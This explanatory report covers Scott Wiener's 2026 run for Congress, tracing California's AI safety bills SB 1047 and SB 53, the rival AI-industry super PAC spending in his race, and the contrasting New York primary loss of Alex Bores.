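# Scott Wiener's 2026 run for Congress and his AI safety record

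## The California AI bills and the political money that followed, 2023 to early 2026

Scott Wiener is a Democratic state senator from San Francisco who in November 2026 won the city's seat in the US House of Representatives, which Nancy Pelosi had held since 1987. He wrote two California safety bills for the most powerful AI systems. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, in 2025. Wiener's race drew attention outside California because AI companies and investors had started to spend heavily on elections. Five months before his win, Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's similar RAISE Act, had lost a House primary in which AI groups spent tens of millions of dollars. Wiener's campaign therefore looked like a second test of whether an AI safety record helps or hurts a candidate. Such a record may win votes, cost the candidate support, or bring in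 money on either side, and we can learn little about one of these effects from evidence on another.

Before he worked on AI, Wiener became known for laws that push cities to allow more housing and laws that protect LGBTQ people. His interest in AI safety dates from early 2023, when people in San Francisco's AI industry began talking to him about the risks. That September he introduced SB 294, which was little more than an outline of a safety law. He introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024.

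### SB 1047

The bill covered very few models. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Such models are usually called frontier models. The bill also applied to anyone who trained a covered model further, if the extra training was large enough and cost more than $10 million.

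Most of the duties applied before training began. A developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test for dangerous abilities and under what conditions it would order a shutdown. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training run, the model and every derivative under the developer's control, so it did not cover copies of an openly released model that others had already downloaded.

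Before release, the developer had to assess the model, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and hold the model back if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That term covered:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same scale of harm from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime for a person;
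- other harms of comparable gravity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

The state attorney general could sue for civil penalties, damages, punitive damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider how its safety protocol compared with those of similar developers. The bill also required yearly outside audits from 2026 and incident reports within 72 hours, protected whistleblowers, created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, and called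 for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

Sources differ slightly on the vote counts. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gave the Assembly tally of 28 August 2024 as 49–15. The office's next release, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, gave the final Senate tally as 29–9. The action history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate. California legislators can add or change votes after the first count, which probably explains the difference. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'* reported an Assembly count of 41–16 at one point.

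Wiener's campaign later used another figure, 32–1, from an earlier Senate vote on the same bill on 21 May 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) records that vote. Legislators amended the bill five more times after it, and nine senators voted no in the final Senate vote.

The opposition organised during those three months. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, endorsed it. Members of Congress from Wiener's own party also opposed it. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote letters against the bill that summer. She praised the veto in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren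 Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), saying that AI regulation belonged at the federal level.

Nancy Pelosi, whose seat Wiener would run for a little over a year later, published her objections to the bill on 16 August 2024 in *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). She called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and "more harmful than helpful" to the goal of California leading in AI while protecting consumers, as Silicon Republic reported in *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024).

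Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a company deployed a system, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. But he accepted much of Wiener's case, writing that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing.

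In his office's response, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that by the governor's account the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". The criticism is fair, because one objection calls for a wider law and the other for a lighter one. The law that Newsom signed a year later met only the second objection.

### SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to propose a better approach. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whom Fortune (2024) described as a vocal opponent of the bill, was one of the group's three leaders. In June 2025 the group recommended what it called "trust but verify", in which companies disclose what they do about risk and outsiders have some way to check.

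SB 53 follows the first half of that formula much more closely than the second. The signed text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but replaces the training-cost test with one based on annual revenue. A "large frontier developer", with revenue of more than $500 million a year, must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and handles incidents. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties.

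The law does not set a standard of safety. It requires a company to state its own standard and then keep to it.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models over 10²⁶ operations; fullest duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Central duty | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
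| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if life is in imminent danger |
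| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, 30% for repeats, plus damages | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and officers, plus contractors and advisers who work on risk | Employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical incidents |

SB 53 answers Newsom's first objection less well than SB 1047, the bill he vetoed. It still applies only to the largest models, and its revenue test exempts small companies that build them from most of its duties. The business groups CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet raised this point in the floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small firms can build powerful models. The larger difference between the bills is that SB 53's duties are much lighter. In a letter in the same analysis, Anthropic supports SB 53 and says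 it avoids the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", which gives some idea of how qualified its support for SB 1047 had been.

### What changed between January and September 2025

Opponents on Wiener's left would later charge that he had watered the law down for industry. Some provisions, including the shutdown duty and liability for harm, were never in SB 53 because Wiener gave them up after the veto. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the new bill only made companies disclose whether they could shut a model down. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September release from Wiener's office, states that the bill "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems".

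Other provisions were in the bill but were later removed. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, Wiener introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, the Senate passed it 37–0 on 28 May, and amendments on 8 July added the disclosure rules for AI companies. Wiener's office announced the amendments the next day in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. That version protected contractors as well as employees and sent incident reports to the attorney general. On 16 July an Assembly committee strengthened the bill by adding outside audits, which were to start in 2030. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee did so over the tech industry's objections.

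This was the high point. The Assembly's appropriations committee sent the bill on with amendments on 29 August, and lawmakers changed the text on 2 September and again on 5 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists what had gone or shrunk since July:

- **Audits.** The requirement disappeared entirely.
- **Fines.** The maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier analysis by the California Legislature had left the sum unspecified, so the higher figure may have stood for only part of the summer.
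- **Whistleblowers.** Contractors lost their protection.
- **Coverage.** The revenue threshold for the fullest duties rose from $100 million to $500 million, and the attorney general lost the power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered.
- **Incidents.** Some kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused actual harm. Under the final text a company need not report the theft of its model weights unless someone dies or is injured.

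The Assembly passed this version 59–7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed to it 29–8 the next day. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

It remains unclear who asked for which cut. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press, a local nonprofit newsroom, that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Five days after the Assembly vote, Wiener said he could not recall many of the details, and his staff declined to say who had made particular edits. In a later Public Press article, Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the groups that sponsored the bill, said companies had pressed Wiener's team about the damage insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. The September cuts did not satisfy the business groups, which still opposed the bill unless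 lawmakers amended it further.

The paper correctly describes who lost protection under the whistleblower clause, but its other claims about the clause are somewhat too strong. Its comparison table lists reports made before harm occurs as "not protected". But the statute protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable one, so the harm need not have happened yet. It also protects reports that the company has violated the act. These provisions don't protect engineers outside the safety team, or safety employees whose concerns fall short of catastrophe and involve no violation of the act.

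SB 53's fines, which have a $1 million maximum, apply when a company fails to publish or send required documents, makes forbidden statements or breaches its own framework, according to a California Legislature analysis. The Public Press had earlier calculated the maximum as $20,000 per life in a disaster that kills 50 people, but the fines are not for deaths, and SB 53 has no special penalty for causing them.

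### The money

Federal law limits what one person can give directly to a candidate for Congress to $3,500 per election in the 2026 cycle. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend any amount on elections as long as it gives nothing to candidates. Its spending for or against a candidate, made without coordinating with any campaign, is called an independent expenditure. Super PACs must name their donors, but certain nonprofits, known as 501(c)(4)s after a section of the tax code, do not have to. When one of these nonprofits gives to a super PAC, the public can see the nonprofit's name but not who funded it, which is why such money is called "dark money".

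California also has an unusual top-two primary, in which all candidates for a House seat appear on the same ballot and the two with the most votes go on to November, whatever their party. In San Francisco, both can easily be Democrats.

AI money entered this system in August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the Assembly, with the launch of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with pledges of more than $100 million. Its main backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna. The investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway have given to its party affiliates, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Brockman gives personally, and OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms.

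The network says it wants a single federal standard for AI, which in practice means a federal law that preempts, or overrides, state laws such as SB 53. Congress had just rejected preemption in the summer of 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to strike a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. President Trump backed preemption in December with an executive order directing the attorney general to sue over state AI laws.

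Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up a rival network late in 2025. Its central organisation is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that favours AI safeguards. It has three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First supports candidates of either party.

Anthropic's donations to Public First Action total $40 million, though many articles still give the earlier figure of $20 million. The company gave $20 million in February 2026 and, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026), announced another $20 million on 22 July. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that backs AI safeguards, as Baeza Garcia reported that month in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation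 advocate super PAC* (2026).

Transformer reported that Anthropic barred Public First Action from using its first gift to "influence federal elections". After the second gift, a company spokesperson described a broader limit covering elections to any federal, state or local office, according to CFi.CN's *Anthropic再捐2000万支持AI监管政策* (2026). If these accounts are accurate, Anthropic's corporate money did not pay for the network's election advertising. The restriction probably matters less than it sounds, because $40 million for lobbying and public education frees other donors' money for campaigns.

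Most of those other donors are unknown. Transformer calculates that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs by spring 2026, and given the earmark, that money must have come from someone other than Anthropic. Before Anthropic's second gift, the group said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Anthropic had given no more than a quarter of that total, so the group's own figures don't fit the common description of the network as chiefly Anthropic's.

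The disclosed donors to the super PACs include several Anthropic employees and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at UC Berkeley. Cohen gave $500,000 and told Transformer that Leading the Future had motivated him in particular. Leading the Future's super PACs, by contrast, name all their donors, though the network also funds a nonprofit, Build American AI, that does not.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (September 2026) reported that AI companies and their leading figures had donated more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and dark money groups for the midterms. That sum includes money from both Anthropic and the backers of Leading the Future, who funded opposite sides of the debate over whether states should pass laws like Wiener's.

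## From the campaign launch to the San Francisco primary, October 2025 to June 2026

Wiener announced his run for Congress on 22 October 2025, about three weeks after Newsom signed SB 53 and two days after Bores entered the race in New York. Pelosi, who was 85, had not yet said whether she would run again. Wiener already had money from an exploratory committee, which took in $933,920, according to ProPublica's *Scott Wiener Congressional Exploratory Committee*. On 6 November Pelosi announced that she would retire, which turned his long-shot challenge into a race for an open seat.

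Two other Democrats had a real chance. Saikat Chakrabarti made a fortune as an early engineer at the payments company Stripe, co-founded the left-wing group Justice Democrats and was Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's first chief of staff. Connie Chan sat on the San Francisco Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, and most of the city's labour unions supported her. Wiener had the endorsement of the state Democratic Party and was the most moderate of the three.

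### One donor's arithmetic

On the day of the launch, the AI safety researcher Eric Neyman published a detailed case for donating to Wiener, as he had done for Bores two days earlier. His benchmark was a dollar given to Bores on the first day of Bores's campaign. He estimated that about $85,000 given that day would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point.

Neyman gave Wiener a 45 percent chance of winning if Pelosi retired and a 10 percent chance if she stayed. He guessed that she was 60 percent likely to retire, though he admitted that he had very little to go on. Together, these estimates gave Wiener about a 31 percent chance overall.

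He then asked how much a donation would change those odds. If Pelosi retired, he thought a dollar would go 90 percent as far for Wiener as for Bores. Advertising costs less in San Francisco, and money matters more in a close race, but Wiener was already well funded and well known. If Pelosi stayed, a dollar would go only 30 percent as far.

Neyman valued Wiener's election at 0.875 of Bores's. He thought Wiener would do about 70 percent as much for AI safety in Congress, but would be one and a half times as likely to reach higher office later. He gave the House seat and the prospect of higher office equal weight, so the sum is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.7 = 0.875. The value of a donation through its effect on Wiener's chances was then:

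0.6 × 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.875 ≈ 0.58

Neyman added 0.06 because strong fundraising might encourage Pelosi to retire, which he thought an extra $1 million would make two percentage points more likely. He added 0.11 for closer ties between Wiener and AI safety advocates. This brought the total to 0.75, meaning he estimated that a dollar to Wiener on launch day was worth about three quarters of a first-day dollar to Bores. Neyman advised people to give Bores the legal maximum first and then give to Wiener, and he gave Wiener $7,000 himself.

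The result depends on guesses, and Neyman said that the 60 percent figure in particular was fragile. He later acknowledged that he had left out a drawback: if Wiener won, California would lose the last two years of his state Senate term. Pelosi's announcement two weeks later, however, removed the largest uncertainty. Neyman had estimated that if her retirement were certain, a dollar given to Wiener on launch day would be worth 97 percent of one given to Bores. His published inputs give about 90 percent, because donations would no longer help encourage her to retire.

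Neyman's main doubt was about what Wiener would do after winning. Wiener had passed laws on many subjects in Sacramento, but Congress passes far fewer, and Neyman expected him to put housing and economic growth first. He thought Wiener might well put AI safety first if the public came to care much more about it.

The 0.11 is a small part of the total, but it bears most directly on whether an AI safety record draws money. Neyman argued that politicians would be less willing to take on fights like the one over SB 1047 if people who cared about the issue did not support them afterwards. He asked readers to donate through a particular link so that Wiener would know why they were giving, and he hoped other politicians would notice.

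### What AI company staff gave

Employees of AI companies did give, and many gave close to the maximum. Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, went through federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 and found these direct donations to Wiener's campaign:

| Employer | Donors | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | about $200,000 |
| OpenAI | 17 | $93,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | about $19,000 |

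That is roughly $312,000 from 55 people, or about $5,700 each, against a limit of $7,000 for the primary and general elections combined. Much of it came in the spring. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reported that the Anthropic employees had given Wiener a little over $110,000 and Bores $186,000 by the end of March. Later filings compiled by Transformer show totals of $202,199 for Wiener and $263,000 for Bores.

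Wiener's AI record is the obvious explanation for most of this money. Many Anthropic employees gave the maximum to both Wiener and Bores, who were running on opposite coasts and were each best known in the AI industry for a safety law. The donations from OpenAI employees are perhaps better evidence, because OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and its president was funding Leading the Future. OpenAI employees gave slightly more to Wiener than to Bores. Anthropic told Transformer that its employees donate as private citizens, and OpenAI has a similar policy.

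Direct donations are worth more to a candidate than the same sum in a super PAC, because the campaign can spend them on staff, events and its own choice of message. Still, Wiener did not depend on AI workers, whose donations come to about 8 percent of the $3.9 million he had raised by mid-May. The share from people worried about AI is higher, since employees of AI safety organisations and related charities also gave.

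One of the Google DeepMind donors was Alex Turner, a safety researcher who has since left the company. He told Mission Local that he gave partly because no federal law made AI companies report cybersecurity incidents to the government. But he did not think most voters shared his priorities, because people were "reasonably preoccupied with putting food on the table".

### The candidates' plans for AI

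*Scott Wiener's Tech Platform*, published by his campaign in May 2026, proposed federal rules that go well beyond SB 53. Large developers would have to publish their safety frameworks and their complete "model specs", which describe how a company trains its AI to behave. They could redact trade secrets, but federal regulators could read the redacted text. The campaign wrote that "transparency is not enough" and also called for minimum safety standards, with independent third parties checking that companies meet them.

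Companies that broke the standards would face steep fines. If a company did so repeatedly and wilfully, a court could order it to stop developing its models until it complied. Wiener also promised to fight any federal attempt to override state AI laws.

Chakrabarti wanted the government to step in earlier, by requiring a company to get a federal licence before it could train a model. The table is based on the comparison Mission Local published when Wiener released his platform.

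| | Wiener | Chakrabarti |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | A civilian regulator for AI safety and security | A Federal AI Safety Administration that tests models itself |
| Permission to train | No licence | A licence, once the company agrees to federal safety standards |
| Data centres | No moratorium; fees on new centres to pay for the grid | A moratorium, as leverage to negotiate regulation |
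| Public research | More federal money for safety research and public computing power | A National AI Lab that does safety research |
| Lost jobs | Larger unemployment benefits and Medicare for All | A federal job guarantee and Medicare for All |
| Taxes | On AI companies and other companies that profit from AI | On AI companies' profits and wealth |

Licensing lets the government stop a dangerous project before it begins, whereas Wiener's court order would come only after a company had broken the rules several times. Wiener's plan would be easier to pass and would slow companies down less. It also brings back the outside checks that legislators cut from SB 53, but not the liability for harm that SB 1047 would have created.

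Chan also favoured regulation and sided with Chakrabarti on the data centre moratorium. A voter who wanted stricter AI rules could therefore have chosen any of the three candidates. Only Wiener had already passed an AI law, which Chakrabarti attacked.

### Did Wiener water down SB 53?

On 20 April 2026 Chakrabarti posted on X that "the AI lobby" had entered the race to fund Wiener's campaign because Wiener had worked with it to weaken California's AI rules. He added, "As his reward, he gets a huge super PAC." New India Abroad reported his claim that Wiener, after meeting lobbyists, had cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and reduced whistleblower protections so far that they were out of line with those in every other industry. Chakrabarti called what remained "practically meaningless".

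He was right that the $1 million fine is small. Even for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that has the full set of duties under SB 53, it is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. But his claim that AI companies spend $1 million every 20 minutes fits only the very largest of them, since that works out to about $26 billion a year.

He was also right that the whistleblower protections shrank. But "every other industry" is a very broad claim, and in the remarks New India Abroad quoted, he did not name another industry's law for comparison.

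Wiener's office would not say who asked for which cut, so Chakrabarti's claim that lobbyists caused the changes is possible but unproven. The main business groups still opposed the final bill, which suggests that Wiener did not give the whole industry what it wanted.

Anthropic is a harder case for Wiener. According to KQED, Anthropic said when it endorsed SB 53 that it already did the kind of safety testing and disclosure the bill required. The law therefore required little new work from Anthropic and put its competitors under the same duties.

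"Practically meaningless" is an exaggeration, since California had not required AI companies to publish safety plans or report serious incidents before SB 53. Chakrabarti could have made a stronger case by pointing out that legislators removed the outside audits, which he did not mention in the quoted remarks.

The claim about a reward is the weakest. Chakrabarti's "AI lobby" combined two networks that were fighting each other. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* recorded no spending by Leading the Future in this race. The AI money behind Wiener came from the Public First network, which had reason to back the author of SB 53 whether or not he had made a deal. In a sense the money was a reward, as Neyman had openly said his own donation was, but it was for passing AI safety bills, not weakening them.

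Wiener usually answered questions about his donors by pointing to his record of taking on corporations, including the AI bills that his opponents targeted. He said that he and his wealthiest donors "have agreements and disagreements", according to The Intercept's *This California Congressional Hopeful Opposes a Billionaire Tax* (2026).

### Who paid for the outside campaign

The "huge super PAC" spent a fairly modest amount in the primary. Filings that Mission Local (2026) examined in May showed that Public First Action gave $500,000 to Abundant Future, a super PAC that tech executives and investors in San Francisco had funded. Transformer also describes the network's support for Wiener as indirect. Some accounts credit the $500,000 to Jobs and Democracy, one of Public First Action's super PACs, which had only about $1 million left at the end of March after spending in North Carolina and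 New York, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

By mid-May, Abundant Future had spent $764,000 on attacking Chakrabarti. Public First Action, which exists to promote AI safeguards, had helped to fund these attacks even though Chakrabarti had the stricter AI plan. The ads and mailers mostly portrayed him as an outsider to the city and weren't about AI policy. Public First Action may have preferred Wiener, who had already passed an AI law, to a newcomer who promised a tougher one.

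Abundant Future's other donors had different reasons to like Wiener. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen gave it $100,000, the most of any individual, and Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, gave $25,000. Both had long supported Wiener's housing laws. They also opposed two taxes headed for the November ballot: a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of California's billionaires, and a San Francisco tax on companies that pay their chief executive more than 100 times what their median worker earns. The Intercept reported that Larsen had put $5 million of his own money into fighting the billionaire tax through one committee alone.

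Wiener came out against both taxes in the spring, which led SEIU California, one of the state's largest unions, to withdraw its endorsement in early April. By comparison, there is little sign that his AI record drove donors away. One of his AI bills had angered Tan, who gave to Abundant Future anyway. Larsen's motives are harder to separate, because he also says he supports candidates who favour AI regulation, and he planned to spend millions on Bores.

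Another super PAC, Families for an Affordable SF, paid for door-to-door canvassing for Wiener. By the end of March, it had raised more than $500,000 and spent more than $260,000, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scott Wiener's super PAC is a dark-money mess*. The group coordinated its canvassing with Wiener's campaign, and the two paid some of the same staff. The Federal Election Commission began allowing such coordination in 2024. Two LGBTQ rights groups also spent money to support Wiener.

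Even with all this help, Wiener spent less than Chakrabarti, who had put nearly $10 million of his own money into the race by mid-May, about 20 times what Public First Action gave to Abundant Future. In late April, CalMatters' *Direct Contributions to Candidates* (2026) listed Chakrabarti's funds at $5.18 million, Wiener's at $3.43 million and Chan's at $389,000.

### The result on 2 June

Wiener led the early count with 41.3 percent, ahead of Chan with 28.6 percent and Chakrabarti with 14.9 percent, according to KTVU's *Live 2026 election results* (2026), and he finished first. Chan gained a little as officials counted the remaining ballots. By 16 June, with every precinct reporting, Wiener had 95,720 votes (40.7 percent) and Chan 69,823 (29.7 percent), according to *California Election Results 2026* (2026) from Edelalon, a private site that tracks the returns. Those are not the certified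 figures, but a lead of almost 26,000 votes left no doubt about who would be on the November ballot.

Money does not explain the candidates' finishing order well. If Chakrabarti's early share of the vote held, he spent at least $250 per vote. Chan had far less money than either opponent but easily beat one of them. 48 Hills (2026), a progressive news site whose writer has a daughter working for Chan, estimated that Wiener and his allies had five times as much money as Chan.

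There is also little evidence that AI decided many votes. In March, Ballotpedia's *California's 11th Congressional District election, 2026 (June 2 top-two primary)* (2026) listed the main messages of Wiener's campaign as resisting Trump, holding health insurers to account, protecting LGBTQ families and banning masks for immigration agents. The messages it listed for Chan and Chakrabarti didn't mention AI either. Speaking to reporters at his campaign office after the primary, Wiener again talked about immigration agents and Trump, and also about science funding. His AI laws may well have won him some votes, but he did not campaign as if he expected them to decide the race.

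Chakrabarti's attack on SB 53 may have cost Wiener some votes on the left, but Wiener still finished first. Pelosi's endorsement of Chan on 18 May is a simpler explanation for Chan's late rise. Chan and Chakrabarti were level in the polls that month. Rodríguez (2026), in *Wiener, Chan advance to general election for CA's 11th Congressional District*, quoted the San Francisco State University political scientist Jason McDaniel, who called the endorsement "a big deal" that moved many voters towards Chan. He also thought that Chakrabarti had failed to win over enough of the city's left. Pelosi had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, but neither Rodríguez nor Mission Local gave the bill as a reason for her endorsement.

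## The Bores race in New York and how its conditions differed

Alex Bores ran in New York's 12th district, which covers midtown and upper Manhattan and is one of the wealthiest and most Democratic in the country. Its longtime representative, Jerry Nadler, announced in September 2025 that he would retire. The winner of the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 was almost certain to take the seat.

Bores was 35 and had sat in the State Assembly since 2023. He had earlier worked as a data scientist at the software company Palantir, and says he left because of its work on immigration enforcement. His best-known law, the RAISE Act, requires major AI companies to file reports on their safeguards against catastrophic risks, defined as those that could injure more than 50 people (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*). They must also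 report dangerous incidents to the state. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after weakening it considerably, so Bores, like Wiener, ended up with a milder law than he first proposed.

### The first target

Leading the Future pledged in November 2025 to keep Bores out of Congress, while the bill awaited Hochul's signature. According to Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, the network described this as payback for his work on the bill and promised to oppose politicians in other states who followed his example. It later accepted the version Hochul signed but kept attacking Bores.

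At first the network argued about AI policy, warning in an early ad of a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules (WYSU, 2026). By June it was also attacking Bores's integrity. During a televised debate on 4 June, its super PAC Think Big ran an ad calling him "bought and sold" by corporate interests, as Izaguirre (2026) reported in *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway's ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated*. That charge could appeal to voters whatever they thought of AI regulation, and in such a liberal district it probably had a better chance of working than an argument for lighter rules.

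Bores made the attacks on him a large part of his campaign. He told voters that Trump's donors had pledged $10 million to stop him because he had passed a strong AI safety law. Three of the five commercials in one break during the June debate were about him. Two of the three supported him, including one in which a robotic voice played an AI super PAC built to destroy him.

Bores had raised $3.65 million by 3 June, more than Micah Lasher, the Assembly colleague who would beat him, but less than two other rivals. Only 12 percent of the contributions he had received by February came from inside the district, which fits a campaign with a national following. It is hard to tell how much of the money was given in response to the attacks, because donors who cared about AI safety, including Neyman, had started giving on the day Bores entered the race, weeks before Leading the Future named him as a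 target.

### The money that came to his defence

By mid-February, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against Bores. The Public First network then put in its first $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, an investor in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million, citing threats to make examples of candidates who wanted AI regulation. Teachers' and professors' unions and the left-wing Working Families Party helped fund Guardrails Alliance, another super PAC with a similar aim.

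Bores's rivals attacked him over this help. Lasher told debate viewers that Bores was giving them "half the story", because Anthropic and a crypto billionaire were spending millions to elect him. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy who was also running, called the race a "civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Both men were simplifying, because Anthropic had barred the Public First network from spending its donation on federal elections. But few voters were likely to follow that distinction, and Leading the Future was making much the same charge in its ads.

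Published spending totals for the race vary widely. Politico's are the most useful because they cover the whole campaign and separate the Public First network from its allies. Politico reported about $8 million spent against Bores and more than $18 million spent for him, including roughly $12 million from Public First.

The totals differ mostly because they were compiled on different dates. In early June, Transformer's tracker listed $4.17 million against Bores and $5.50 million for him. By 17 June, Brown and colleagues counted $7.6 million against him and more than $10 million for him. The totals also cover different committees. Transformer tracks selected groups with known ties to the AI industry, according to its *About This Tracker*, and its early June page did not include Guardrails Alliance. Bores said after the vote that his opponents had spent over $10 million, which is closer to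 what they had pledged than to what they reported spending.

### A defeat by 4,303 votes

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 41,940 | 38.9% |
| Alex Bores | 37,637 | 34.9% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 11,719 | 10.9% |
| Nina Schwalbe | 7,819 | 7.2% |
| George Conway | 6,588 | 6.1% |

Nadler endorsed Lasher, who had once worked for him, as did Governor Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg. A super PAC that Bloomberg backed spent $10 million to support Lasher, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Together with the $8 million that Leading the Future spent against Bores, this roughly equaled the outside spending in support of Bores.

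Lasher also supported AI regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and backed a moratorium on data centres, as Axios reported in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Bores had co-sponsored a one-year moratorium in New York that passed the legislature that June, although Politico presented the issue as a difference between the two men. Bores was asked during the campaign to name a policy on which he and Lasher disagreed, and could not think of one. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

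### What the defeat meant

Leading the Future followed the model of Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, which in 2024 spent $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown and $10 million against Senate candidate Katie Porter. Both lost, and other politicians became warier of regulating crypto. Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that this strategy could not work for AI. Most voters pay no attention to crypto, so politicians lose nothing by dropping the subject, but voters increasingly care about AI, so an attack by the AI industry can help its target.

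Piper published this the day before Bores lost. His defeat makes the headline look premature, but it does not refute the argument, which is about whether the attacks hurt him.

Supporters of AI regulation nevertheless interpreted the result much as Piper would have. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Brad Carson, who co-leads the Public First network, called the loss a "tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory" because it had shown how much money his side could raise. The Information called the result a Pyrrhic victory for Leading the Future because the group's attacks had turned a local primary into national news about AI.

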